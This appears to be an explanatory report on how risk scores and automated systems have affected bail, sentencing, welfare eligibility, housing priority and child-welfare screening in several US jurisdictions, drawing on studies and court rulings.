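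One would also expect some amplification from turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. If 55% of one group and 30% of another have high scores, and a model's only input is a person's group, its most accurate prediction is "high" for everyone in the first group and "low" for everyone in the second. A court that used the probabilities directly would avoid this amplification.

The most important claim for policy is that making such models fairer does little harm to society. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai adjusted their model until it rated similar shares of Black and other defendants as low risk, and checked the result against new arrests, using Barenstein's correction. The adjusted model achieved this equality by rating almost everyone as low risk (607 of 621 Black defendants and 614 of the 623 others). Of the 441 people who had a new arrest, it rated 421 as low risk, compared with 231 for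 the original model.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that many of these apparent mistakes correct for biased arrests. That may be true of some of the Black defendants, but that explanation can't easily justify the results for the other defendants, since the model rated 171 of the 179 who had new arrests as low risk.

The case for a second adjusted model, meant to equalise error rates, is stronger. Its overall accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 76.5% for the unadjusted model in that test. It wrongly flagged 39 people, down from 141, but missed 261 people who had new arrests, up from 151. Whether that is a good trade depends on what those extra 110 people did, which these figures don't show, because an arrest for driving with an expired licence counts the same as one for armed robbery.

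## How do risk scores change the sentences judges give?

A risk score, however biased, affects a defendant only if somebody acts on it. ProPublica's error rates measure how often COMPAS rated defendants wrongly, but they don't show how many of those defendants went to jail because of the rating. Even an unbiased score could do a lot of harm if judges took high scores seriously only when the defendant was Black.

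The law review article *Judging Risk* argued that the debate over risk assessment had neglected how judges use it in practice. By 2023, courts in 27 states used some form of risk assessment at sentencing, according to a list in the *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) to a study of Virginia. Only a few studies have measured how this affected sentences.

### Broward County before and after COMPAS

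*Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, covers Broward County, which ProPublica also investigated. The researchers compared more than ten thousand court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS, and looked at whether each sentence included confinement. To work out which factors a fair comparison has to hold constant, they used a directed acyclic graph, a diagram with an arrow from each factor to whatever the researchers think it influences. For example, an arrow might run from a person's criminal record to the judge's decision.

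After COMPAS was introduced, judges confined defendants with low scores much less often than they had confined comparable defendants before, and those with high scores much more often. Overall, they confined a smaller share of both Black and white defendants, but the gap between the two groups grew.

A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. Suppose judges confined 50% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants before they used risk scores. After they start using the scores, they confine 60% of defendants rated high risk and 20% of those rated low risk, whatever their race.

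| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confined before the score | 50% | 40% |
| Rated high risk | 60% | 25% |
| Confined after the score | 44% | 30% |

Both groups are better off, and the judges treat people with the same rating identically, yet the gap between the groups has grown from 10 percentage points to 14. This would be progress to someone who mainly wants fewer people behind bars, but perhaps not to someone whose main concern is racial equality.

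The weakness of before-and-after studies is that other things change too. A new prosecutor or a change in sentencing policy could also have reduced confinement in Broward County, and the diagram helps account only for factors the researchers thought of and could measure. Bahl and colleagues themselves write of "potential associations". The county also used COMPAS mainly for decisions about release before trial, so some of the effect on sentences may be indirect. For instance, a defendant who is released and keeps a job while awaiting trial may look like a better candidate for probation.

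*Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), describes a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies of risk assessment that found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. The review calls this a small reduction, although it would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the estimate deserves little confidence.

### Virginia's sentencing tools

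The evidence from Virginia is stronger because its tool had a sharp cutoff and applied to only some defendants. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, it set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. Its sentencing commission designed a points-based score to choose which offenders to divert.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes how the commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to find out what predicted a new felony conviction within three years. The resulting score assigned points for factors such as age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the 9 points for having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult.

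From July 2002, a probation officer or prosecutor filled in the worksheet for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's guidelines recommended jail or prison. If the total was below the cutoff, the cover sheet had a box ticked to show the judge that the person was "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", but the judge could ignore the recommendation.

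Stevenson and Doleac compared people on either side of the cutoff. People who score just below it are much like those who score just above it, so a sudden jump in sentences at that point probably comes from the recommendation. People just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The tool also changed sentences far from the cutoff, raising them by about 10% for the riskiest fifth of defendants and lowering them by about 7% for the least risky fifth.

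Researchers compared eligible and ineligible defendants in the two years before and after the tool's introduction. The share of eligible defendants who went to jail or prison did not change. Judges apparently treated an unticked box as a reason to be tougher, although the state intended the tool only to lighten sentences.

The 2019 version of the study estimated that new felony convictions rose by about one percentage point. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude more cautiously that there was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

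A separate tool for sex offenders had the opposite purpose. A high score raised the top of the recommended sentence range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score left the range unchanged. Yet after courts began using the tool, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges suggested to the researchers that this happened because a low score protects a judge from blame if someone who received a light sentence commits another crime.

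### Why judges departed from the score

Judges followed the recommendation to divert a nonviolent offender in only 44% of cases. They departed from it most clearly for young people. According to the online appendix, defendants under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter than those of older defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge.

Part of that difference may come from criminal records rather than deliberate leniency. A 20-year-old gets 13 points for his age, so he needs fewer points for past crimes to reach the same total as a 40-year-old. A judge who ignored age might still give him a shorter sentence for his lighter record. Adjusting for the recommended sentence should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all.

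Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider immature people less to blame. But youth also raises a defendant's risk score, because young people reoffend more. A judge who rejects a high score because the defendant is young may agree with the prediction but disagree about how much it should matter.

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. In the 2019 version of their paper, the tool's introduction made defendants under 23 about 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants. With full compliance, the increase would have been 15 points.

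Full compliance would also have reduced incarceration overall, but the size of the reduction depends on what "diversion" means. In one simulation in the appendix, no low-risk defendant serves any time, and the incarceration rate falls by 19 points. In another, low-risk defendants who would have gone to prison get a year in jail instead, and the rate falls by 7 points. In a third, the rate rises by 5 points. The rise is probably an artefact, because that simulation gives each high-risk defendant the average sentence for similar people, which is rarely zero even if many of them got probation.

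White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be classified as low risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. The study found no evidence that the tool widened the racial gap in sentences statewide, though it couldn't rule out a relative increase of about 12% in Black defendants' sentences. The gap did widen in the courts where judges responded most to the tool, partly because judges there were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

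The tool also predicted reconviction only slightly better than guessing. In a randomly chosen pair of one person who was convicted again and one who wasn't, the reconvicted person has the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a much more complex model with more data, including race, and its figure was only 59%. They think scores for a more varied group of offenders would look more accurate, but a better formula would probably not have helped much for these defendants.

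### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Most of the other good evidence comes from bail decisions, not sentencing. A judge setting bail mainly considers whether a defendant who hasn't been convicted of the charge will return to court and stay out of trouble until then. A sentencing judge also has to decide how much punishment the crime deserves. A risk score would probably have more influence on bail, so we can't infer from these studies how much scores change prison terms.

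In June 2011, Kentucky began advising judges not to require money for bail from anyone with a low or moderate risk score. According to Megan Stevenson's 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, the release rate for these defendants rose by four percentage points. It would have risen by 37 points, from 63% to 100%, if judges had always followed the advice.

Kentucky judges had access to risk scores before the 2011 reform, so researchers can separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) used high-risk defendants as a comparison group because the reform introduced no new advice for them. The advice increased the use of bail without money by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%. Another version of the paper reports an increase of 30% to 40% for defendants near the cutoff. These figures are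 consistent with the small rise in releases, because some of the defendants would have paid their bail and gone home anyway.

The advice added little information if judges already knew from the score how risky someone was. Albright suggests that following the advice instead let judges share the blame with the legislature when a released defendant committed a crime. Judges in Virginia gave much the same explanation for lighter sentences after low scores.

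White defendants benefited more than Black defendants with the same scores. The advice raised white defendants' chance of bail without money by 17.5 percentage points and Black defendants' chance by 9.4 points. Most of this gap came from differences between judges, as those who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less. When Albright's model allowed each judge to respond differently to the advice, the gap shrank by 75%.

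If every Kentucky judge had followed the advice based on the scores, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get bail that required no money, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Judges' uneven use of the scores contributed more to this gap than racial differences in the scores, which widened the gap in the invented example for Broward County.

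### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score for people awaiting trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the PSA as a weighted index of nine factors, mainly from a person's criminal history but also including age. The PSA estimates the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns these estimates into a recommendation about bail.

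From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court commissioners saw the PSA and the recommendation in a random half of first hearings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which show that commissioners responded to the scores. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, commissioners released 45% without cash bail when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't.

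But the trial found that the score made no significant difference to new criminal activity, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial fairness. About 28% of defendants in the hearings with the PSA went on to new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the others.

Danser and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The PSA didn't separate risky from less risky people well in Dane County, and bail itself may have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on whether they had to pay bail. If that is right, changing bail decisions could not have achieved much, even with a perfect score.

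*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used interim data on 1,891 first arrests to test whether the PSA made decisions more accurate. Accuracy is hard to measure because nobody knows whether a person who had to pay cash bail would have stayed out of trouble without it.

Random assignment avoids the problem. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each half. Each half will contain about the same number of people who would commit no new crime if released without cash bail, even though nobody knows that number. If the judge releases 600 of these people without cash bail when no score is provided and 580 when one is, the score must have led to about 20 more unnecessary demands for cash.

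With this method, the researchers found no significant change in errors of either kind. When judges didn't see the PSA's recommendation, their decisions differed from it in slightly more than 30% of cases, and seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Following the PSA automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to judges, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. The researchers also tested Llama 3, an older language model, and it was too harsh in the same way.

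Another randomised trial of the PSA took place in four Utah counties, where judges made the first decision about release from written files, without a hearing. Researchers obtained the same police affidavits and other materials that the judges saw (*Triage Score*, 2026). This should make it easier to work out why judges and scores disagree, because in most studies a judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that the data don't record.

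### Are judges better without scores?

Defenders of risk scores point out that judges working alone are also inconsistent and biased. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review offers plenty of evidence for this. Experiments have found that judges are prone to anchoring, which means giving too much weight to a number they happen to have seen, and to bias against people outside their own group. Asylum judges reach very different results even when cases are assigned at random.

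The best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm is a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In a simulation, an algorithm could reduce "crime" by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime, while reducing racial disparities. "Crime" in this study mostly meant failing to appear in court.

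A simulation like this assumes that judges would follow the algorithm's recommendations, but judges in Virginia did so less than half the time. Stevenson and Doleac also argue that such studies may overstate judges' mistakes, since a judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may be doing so on purpose. That argument is weaker for the Kleinberg study than for sentencing, because the law required the judges in that study to consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest.

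In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a US city and found that 90% of judges did worse than the risk-scoring algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of information it didn't have and reacted less to striking but uninformative details.

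This may not conflict with the Dane County finding that judges outperformed the PSA, because the two studies tested different algorithms and Dane County's recommendation depended on a cutoff for cash bail as well as on a prediction. A score that ranks defendants sensibly can still do worse than judges if the cutoff is too strict. Neither study shows that algorithms or judges are better in general.

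There is also little sign so far that judges defer blindly to risk scores, the way recruiters deferred to biased recommendations in the University of Washington experiment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and judges in Virginia seemed to use them less over time.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that, just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detention seems to have done little for public safety.

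## Why did Indiana's automated welfare system deny so many people?

In late 2007, Indiana began replacing local welfare caseworkers with online forms, call centres and a queue of tasks run by software. The change took away most of the workers' discretion, whereas a judge can still ignore a risk score. The new system didn't score anyone, but many people who qualified for benefits lost them because a document went missing or a phone call was missed. In its letters to them, the state gave the reason as "failure to cooperate".

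The case is well known mainly because of *Automating Inequality* (2018), a book by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks. It examines three attempts to automate services for poor Americans: Indiana's, a system for housing homeless people in Los Angeles, and a model predicting child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. She argues that such tools continue a long history of profiling and punishing the poor. Russell-Prywata writes in *Book Review* that Eubanks spent a lot of time in all three places and combined the stories of claimants and staff with statistics and other research.

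In an NPR interview, "Automating Inequality", Virginia Eubanks acknowledged that she could have found three systems that worked well, but she wanted to report on people whose voices were missing from debates about algorithms. Her book is therefore better evidence of how these systems fail than of how often they do. Court records also document Indiana's failure, because the state and IBM, its main contractor, fought over it for almost a decade.

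### What the state wanted to fix

Governor Mitch Daniels called the old system "America's worst welfare system" and complained of errors, fraud, waste and poor service. He had some good reasons to change it. According to an appeals court opinion, Vaidik (2014), in *State v. Int'l Bus. Machs. Corp.*, claimants were making more than two million unnecessary trips to welfare offices a year, and Indiana had the country's worst record of moving people from welfare into work. Letting people apply by phone or online was a sensible response to the unnecessary trips.

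The evidence of fraud is less clear. Eubanks told NPR that Daniels kept returning to one case, in which two caseworkers had colluded with claimants to steal about $8,000. In *Want to Cut Welfare?*, a 2015 article in The Nation, she cited the state's estimate that it had misspent 5.3% of its food-stamp money in 2005, a figure that would include honest mistakes. However, the first judge to hear the dispute with IBM found that fraud had been "rampant" and that the new system ended it. The Indiana Supreme Court repeated this finding in its opinion without stating how much money was involved.

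In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM, which led a group of companies that included Affiliated Computer Services (ACS). Online forms and regional call centres replaced about 1,500 local caseworkers. Each caseworker had been responsible for particular families, but now software put tasks in a queue and any available worker took the next one. A retired caseworker told Eubanks that the task system had come to control their work.

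The project started in twelve counties and had problems immediately. The state still expanded it to 59 of Indiana's 92 counties before stopping the expansion.

### One application, step by step

*Perdue v. Gargano* (Dickson, 2012), a ruling on a lawsuit by claimants, sets out the official procedure, and Eubanks's articles describe what went wrong with it. Suppose a woman in Muncie, the largest city in the first group of counties, applies for food stamps.

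1. She fills in an online form. Like most applicants, she has to do this at a library, clinic or similar place, where the staff have had little training and are receiving little or no money for helping her.
2. The software schedules an interview by phone. In a 2013 post on her website, Eubanks wrote that interviewers often called hours or even days late. If the woman misses the call, or uses up her phone credit on hold and can't receive a callback, she has failed to cooperate.
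3. She receives Form 2032, which has ticks next to the kinds of information she must prove, such as her identity or bank balance. The form gives examples of acceptable documents, and the interviewer sometimes adds a note about particular ones.
4. She faxes her papers to a processing centre in Marion, 40 miles away. So many documents disappeared there that advocates called it "the black hole in Marion". Her application is incomplete if one page is too dark to read or somebody files it under the wrong case.
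5. The deadline passes, and she gets a letter with a standard phrase such as "Failure to cooperate in verifying income". The letter doesn't say which document is missing.
6. She can appeal, but a legal aid lawyer told Eubanks that it might take a year to win.

The same phrase could describe someone who refused to send a payslip, someone who forgot, or someone whose payslip the processing centre had lost. Eubanks describes a nun who repeatedly tried to reschedule an interview, then missed it because she was playing the church organ, and an eighty-year-old woman who didn't call a hotline while she was in hospital with heart failure.

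The best-known case is Omega Young's. In the autumn of 2008 she received a letter telling her to renew her Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. She had ovarian cancer, and she called her local office to say she was in hospital and couldn't make the renewal appointment. The state cut her off for failure to cooperate. Eubanks told NPR that Young could no longer afford her medication or rent, and lost her food stamps and free transport to medical appointments. She died on March 1, 2009, the day before she won her appeal and the state restored her benefits.

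### Rules without discretion

Indiana's software scheduled interviews, stored scanned documents and assigned tasks, while people still did much of the processing. Nobody trained a model, so there was no badly chosen label and no proxy for race among a model's inputs. Most of the rules were also ordinary, since any welfare office asks for proof of income and sets a deadline.

The biggest change was in how the state handled missing paperwork. Previously, a local caseworker who knew the family could phone them about a missing payslip. Under the new system, the person who noticed the gap had probably never spoken to the applicant. Eubanks wrote in The Nation that workers no longer had the authority to help people get the proof they needed. Applicants therefore had to find and fix mistakes themselves, including mistakes made by the state or its contractors.

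Eubanks points out that until the 1960s white caseworkers used their discretion under vague "suitable home" rules to keep Black families off welfare. Strict rules can protect claimants from such prejudice, but in Indiana they also stopped well-meaning staff from correcting trivial errors.

Eubanks also blamed performance targets that rewarded speed, because denying an application was a quick way to clear it from the backlog. The contract lends some support to this. IBM had to pay damages when it missed certain timeliness targets, according to the Indiana Supreme Court's first ruling on the contract, *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (David, 2016). Penalties for inaccurate processing were due to start only once the system was running in every county, which never happened. If a claimant appealed, the state, not IBM, paid for the hearing. These terms don't prove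 that call-centre staff closed cases to meet targets, but staff had more incentive to work quickly than accurately.

Eubanks also asks whether the state wanted people to lose benefits. Indiana's welfare rolls had fallen by only 6% in the decade after the federal welfare reform of 1996, compared with 58% nationally, and similar projects in Florida and Texas had already gone badly. But in 2007 the state added a new health insurance plan for poor residents to the same system, which would be odd if its main aim was to shrink the rolls. It seems easier to show that the state was indifferent to wrongful denials than that it planned them.

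The Indiana case is also weaker evidence of racial bias than of error and opacity. Russell-Prywata notes that Eubanks found a disproportionate effect on people of colour, but gives no figures. Disabled people were the most obviously disadvantaged group. A deaf woman told a public meeting in Muncie that call-centre staff didn't understand the relay service she used for phone calls, and people in wheelchairs struggled to reach the phone before the caller hung up.

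### What the million denials show

Eubanks reports a million denials in the first three years of the project, 54% more than in the three years before. That implies about 650,000 in the earlier period. But in 2013 she had put the total at more than 700,000, and Russell-Prywata says denials doubled.

These totals include people who didn't qualify, so they don't measure how many denials were wrong. Applications also rose sharply during the recession. A 54% rise in applications would account for the whole increase in denials, even if the state turned down the same share of applicants as before.

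The 54% figure may also understate the problem. The total appears to cover the whole state, although 33 counties never got the new system, and a three-year period starting with the contract includes nearly a year before the first counties switched. If the extra denials were concentrated in the counties that switched, the increase there was larger.

Delaware County, which includes Muncie, gives a better idea of the effect. By February 2008, a few months after the switch, the number of households receiving food stamps there had fallen by more than 7%, while requests for food assistance across Indiana had risen by 4%. Both changes came before the floods later that year and the worst of the recession.

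The most useful figure would be the share of denials that were wrong. Federal food-stamp reviews measure this separately from payment errors, because a wrongful denial involves no payment. A state can reduce its payment errors by rejecting every doubtful application, even if many of the applicants qualify. Privacy International's *Review of Automating Inequality* reports that Indiana's error rate in denying eligible people tripled. That would be strong evidence, but the page summarizes a magazine's review of the book and doesn't give the rates.

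The federal agency that oversees Medicaid wrote to Indiana in 2009 about complaints of unanswered applications, people wrongly removed from the programme, and denials that didn't properly explain the right to appeal. It told Indiana that the state was breaking federal rules.

### Indiana v. IBM

State officials praised the project for much of the time it ran. In December 2008 Daniels called it "far better than what preceded it". Three months later the state sent IBM a list of 36 problems, including long waits, wrongly categorised documents and letters that never reached claimants. The two sides agreed on a plan to fix them, but applications weren't processed any faster. In October 2009 the state cancelled the contract, and Daniels described the project as a "flawed concept that simply did not work out in practice". Its replacement, the hybrid system, kept the technology but returned decisions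 to local offices and gave claimants more contact with staff.

The state and IBM sued each other on the same day in May 2010. The courts had to decide who had broken the contract, not who had harmed claimants.

IBM won the first ruling in 2012. Judge David Dreyer found that the state hadn't proved a breach serious enough to justify cancelling the contract for cause. He awarded IBM about $62.7 million in fees and interest, including $40 million he had granted before the trial. In a passage quoted by Governing, he blamed both sides for "misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition".

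The appeals court reversed his finding on breach in 2014, and the Indiana Supreme Court agreed with it in 2016, for somewhat different reasons. The contract let the state cancel over a series of failures that were serious together, even if none was serious enough alone. David held that IBM's failures met this test. IBM had consistently missed timeliness targets, and its executives admitted that the state had reason to be dissatisfied.

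IBM blamed the recession, the floods and a surge of applications to the new health plan. The court rejected this because IBM had never used the contract's procedures for dealing with a recession or a natural disaster, and the state had paid it extra for the health plan. IBM also argued that the real problem was the state's decision to reduce face-to-face contact. The court replied that IBM presumably wouldn't have signed the contract if it had thought the plan couldn't work. That settles who should pay, but IBM may still have been right that reducing face-to-face contact was the real problem. Texas, whose system Indiana had copied, cancelled its own pilot in 2007.

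The case then went back to Dreyer, who awarded the state nothing. The Supreme Court ordered a change of judge, and in 2017 the new judge, Heather Welch, set the damages at $128 million. This included $125 million in direct damages and $3 million in indirect damages, the most the contract allowed for each. She subtracted the $49.5 million that the state owed IBM for equipment and subcontracts, and about $0.3 million for extra work, which left IBM owing $78.2 million.

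Most of the damages covered the cost of the hybrid system, which IBM called a different and more expensive product. The Indiana Court of Appeals disagreed in 2018, because IBM had promised face-to-face service and a "Help Center" in every county from the start. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld the damages in June 2019 in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (David, 2019). Justice Slaughter dissented on this point. He argued that the hybrid system could hardly have been part of the contract already, because the state had tried to buy it from IBM as an addition.

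The last argument was about interest on the money owed to IBM. Indiana Office of Court Services' *Int'l Bus. Machines Corp. v. State* (2019), a summary of the court's October opinion, gives March 14, 2018, as the date the interest started. The $78.2 million was for the state rather than the people who had lost their benefits.

### The claimants' own lawsuit

Claimants went to court before the state or IBM did. The ACLU of Indiana, a civil liberties group, sued in 2008 on behalf of Sheila Perdue, and the case became a class action. Perdue has severe hearing loss. When she had to renew her benefits in December 2007, she couldn't hear the interviewer properly over the phone and asked to meet in person, but the interviewer refused. She took her papers to a Help Center, where nobody would help her with the forms, so she completed them as well as she could. The state then ended her benefits for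 failure to cooperate.

In 2012 the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that the state's denial letters were unconstitutional. The letters gave reasons such as "failure to cooperate in verifying income", but the court held that they had to explain what the person had failed to do. The state argued that claimants could work this out from Form 2032, but that form went out before the decision and so couldn't explain it. Printing a phone number on the letter wasn't enough either, because the state can't make claimants call to find out why it denied them. The court noted that better letters would cost little, because the state must already know its reasons.

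The claimants also argued that federal law let the state deny food stamps only to people who refused to cooperate, not to those who failed to. The court held that failure was enough, although the federal rules also require that the delay be the household's fault and that the agency have given the help it owes. The claimants hadn't argued that the state violated those conditions, so the court didn't decide what should happen when the agency loses the documents.

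Perdue won the right to reasonable help with her disability, but not necessarily a caseworker of her own. The ACLU of Indiana says the ruling led the state to change how it takes applications.

Similar complaints have returned since Indiana began rechecking the eligibility of 1.8 million people in 2025. Indiana Public Media's *The human cost of fighting fraud, ending emergency Medicaid* (2026) reports that Medicaid enrolment fell by 343,000 in a year, and that claimants complained that applications went unread and caseworkers missed appointments. Many of the 343,000 may no longer have qualified, because the state had required very little proof for the previous four and a half years. But News From The States describes a five-year-old boy who lost his coverage days after his mother took the requested documents to her local office.

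## What did scoring do in Los Angeles and Allegheny County?

Unlike Indiana's system, the other two systems in Eubanks's book scored people. Los Angeles used a questionnaire to rank homeless people for housing, and a high score could get someone a home. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a statistical model to help decide which families to investigate for child neglect. A high score there can lead to a visit from an investigator.

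### Ranking homeless people in Los Angeles

Los Angeles has far more homeless people than homes to offer them. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) said it would need a 250% increase in permanent housing to move people quickly off the streets and out of shelters, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023). The region uses coordinated entry, in which agencies assess everyone the same way and fill vacancies by a shared order of priority. Federal rules require an order of this kind for certain housing funds, according to The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024).

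In 2013, Los Angeles County's system adopted the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index: Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a points-based questionnaire developed by two consulting groups. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) describes 34 questions, mostly yes-or-no, about a person's housing history, risks, daily life and health. The answers produce a score from 0 to 17. Staff called matchers then steered the people with the highest scores towards the housing with the most support, though a matcher and a caseworker could agree that a score misrepresented someone's needs.

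According to the radio station KNKX, people who report long-term homelessness, mental illness or drug use get higher scores and move up the list. The same admissions can be dangerous. *Let them eat data*, a review of Eubanks's book, says that agencies could share the answers with the police without consent or a warrant, and that the people answering didn't necessarily know this. They also had little idea what they might gain. The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) quotes an instruction from an information packet for staff: "DO NOT VOLUNTEER THE SCORE OR THE SCORING PROCESS". The instruction was probably meant to stop people exaggerating, but it also kept honest people from weighing the risk of an answer against its benefit.

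White people tend to score higher. *Coordinated Entry Systems* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019) studied four areas, including the county around Portland, Oregon, and found that people of colour scored significantly lower on average and that white people got priority for permanent supportive housing, which combines a lasting home with services. The Markup found that Black and Latino people also scored lower in Los Angeles. The gap in scores was wider in the version for people under 25. Black people made up about 9% of the county's population in 2022 but 30% of its homeless people.

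Small differences in average scores matter a lot when housing is this scarce. As an invented example, suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves with averages of 8 and 7 and a standard deviation of 3. If there is enough housing for everyone who scores at least 8, 50% of the first group and 37% of the second get it. If there is only enough for people who score at least 13, the shares fall to 4.8% and 2.3%, so the first group's chance is about twice the second's.

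A lower average score doesn't prove that the questionnaire is biased, because the groups might differ in how much help they need. To test for bias, researchers would have to measure need without relying on what people tell a case manager, because someone who distrusts officials or has an undiagnosed illness may score too low.

The score may also fail to measure need well for anyone. Slides from a webinar hosted by APHSA (2020), an association of US human services agencies, summarise an evaluation of a homelessness assessment, apparently the VI-SPDAT. People's results varied too much when they took it twice, and interviewers disagreed too much on four items. The score was only marginally associated with returning to homeless services. These findings make it harder to argue that the racial gap reflects a real difference in need.

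### What replaced the ranking

LAHSA acknowledged "troubling racial disparities" and worked with university researchers on a new tool. Their project, *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), ran from March 2020 to May 2023. According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), LAHSA now has a revised questionnaire and uses the score as one factor in deciding who is eligible, instead of ranking everyone by it. A one-point difference should therefore matter less, except near an eligibility cutoff, but the agency still needs another way to choose among eligible people. City councilmember Nithya Raman told The Markup that she would withhold judgment until data showed how the changes affected who got housing.

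Allegheny County's experience suggests she was right to wait. The county replaced the VI-SPDAT with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which estimates people's risk from records the county already holds. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) reports that the new scores were similar across racial groups and that staff followed them more closely. But it found no evidence that racial differences in who received services had shrunk. It attributes this partly to a backup questionnaire for people with inadequate county records, and partly to eligibility factors that differ between groups, such as chronic homelessness and veteran status.

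### Scoring calls in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's child welfare office began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report that meets the state's definition of child abuse. Call screeners and their supervisors decide whether to investigate the other reports, which mostly allege neglect. In 2017, these other reports made up 11,751 of the 15,768 the office received.

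According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the model draws on a county database that links 21 sources, including child welfare files, publicly funded mental health and addiction treatment, and jail bookings. It does not use race as an input. The model scores every child in the household from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score.

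The developers, led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology, trained the first version on nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014. That version predicted whether a court would place the child in foster care within two years if the county investigated, and whether someone would report the child again within two years if it didn't.

The county dropped the second label, new reports to the hotline, in November 2018. It had found that these reports were less closely related to serious abuse, and that Black children were most overrepresented at the stage when people decide to call. Neighbours and teachers make those calls, so a model that predicts new reports partly predicts whom they suspect.

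The current version therefore predicts only removal from home. The second version ranked a child who was removed above one who wasn't about 76% of the time, much better than the 58% for Virginia's sentencing tool on the equivalent test.

The highest and lowest scores also set a default decision. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), in a review of research on the tool, explains that a score of 18 to 20 with a child under 16 in the home triggers a "high-risk protocol". The screener sees this label instead of a number, and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and there is no child under 7, the software preselects the option not to investigate. Supervisors can override either default, and investigators never see the score.

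Staff have used that freedom often. Under the first version of the software, they investigated 61% of the reports it marked as "mandatory" investigations and 31% of those with low scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a glitch produced some wrong scores. Screeners' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the ones they were shown, probably because they had other information about the families.

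More recent evidence also suggests that child welfare workers don't follow scores blindly. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on a family's history or lacked context, and they seldom changed their decisions to match it.

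### Does the score mistake poverty for bad parenting?

Eubanks argues that the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting", in a passage quoted in a letter to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018). Her main reason is that the county has data only on people who use public services. Its database records a mother's treatment for depression at a public clinic, but not the same treatment from a private therapist she pays herself. A county official, Erin Dalton, told Eubanks, "We definitely oversample the poor", but added that the data could still help protect children.

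The county published a reply in January 2018, saying that Eubanks's account had numerous inaccuracies. One of its arguments, repeated in the 2019 FAQ, is that receiving public benefits lowers the score for 45% of families compared with similar families who don't receive them. Eubanks (2018) responded on her website that this suggested benefits raised the score for the other 55%.

Neither figure settles much. Benefits may have made no difference for some of the 55%, and a percentage of families doesn't show how many points anyone gained or lost. The county's comparison also holds everything else about a family constant, so it doesn't address the complaint that the database already has more data about poor families.

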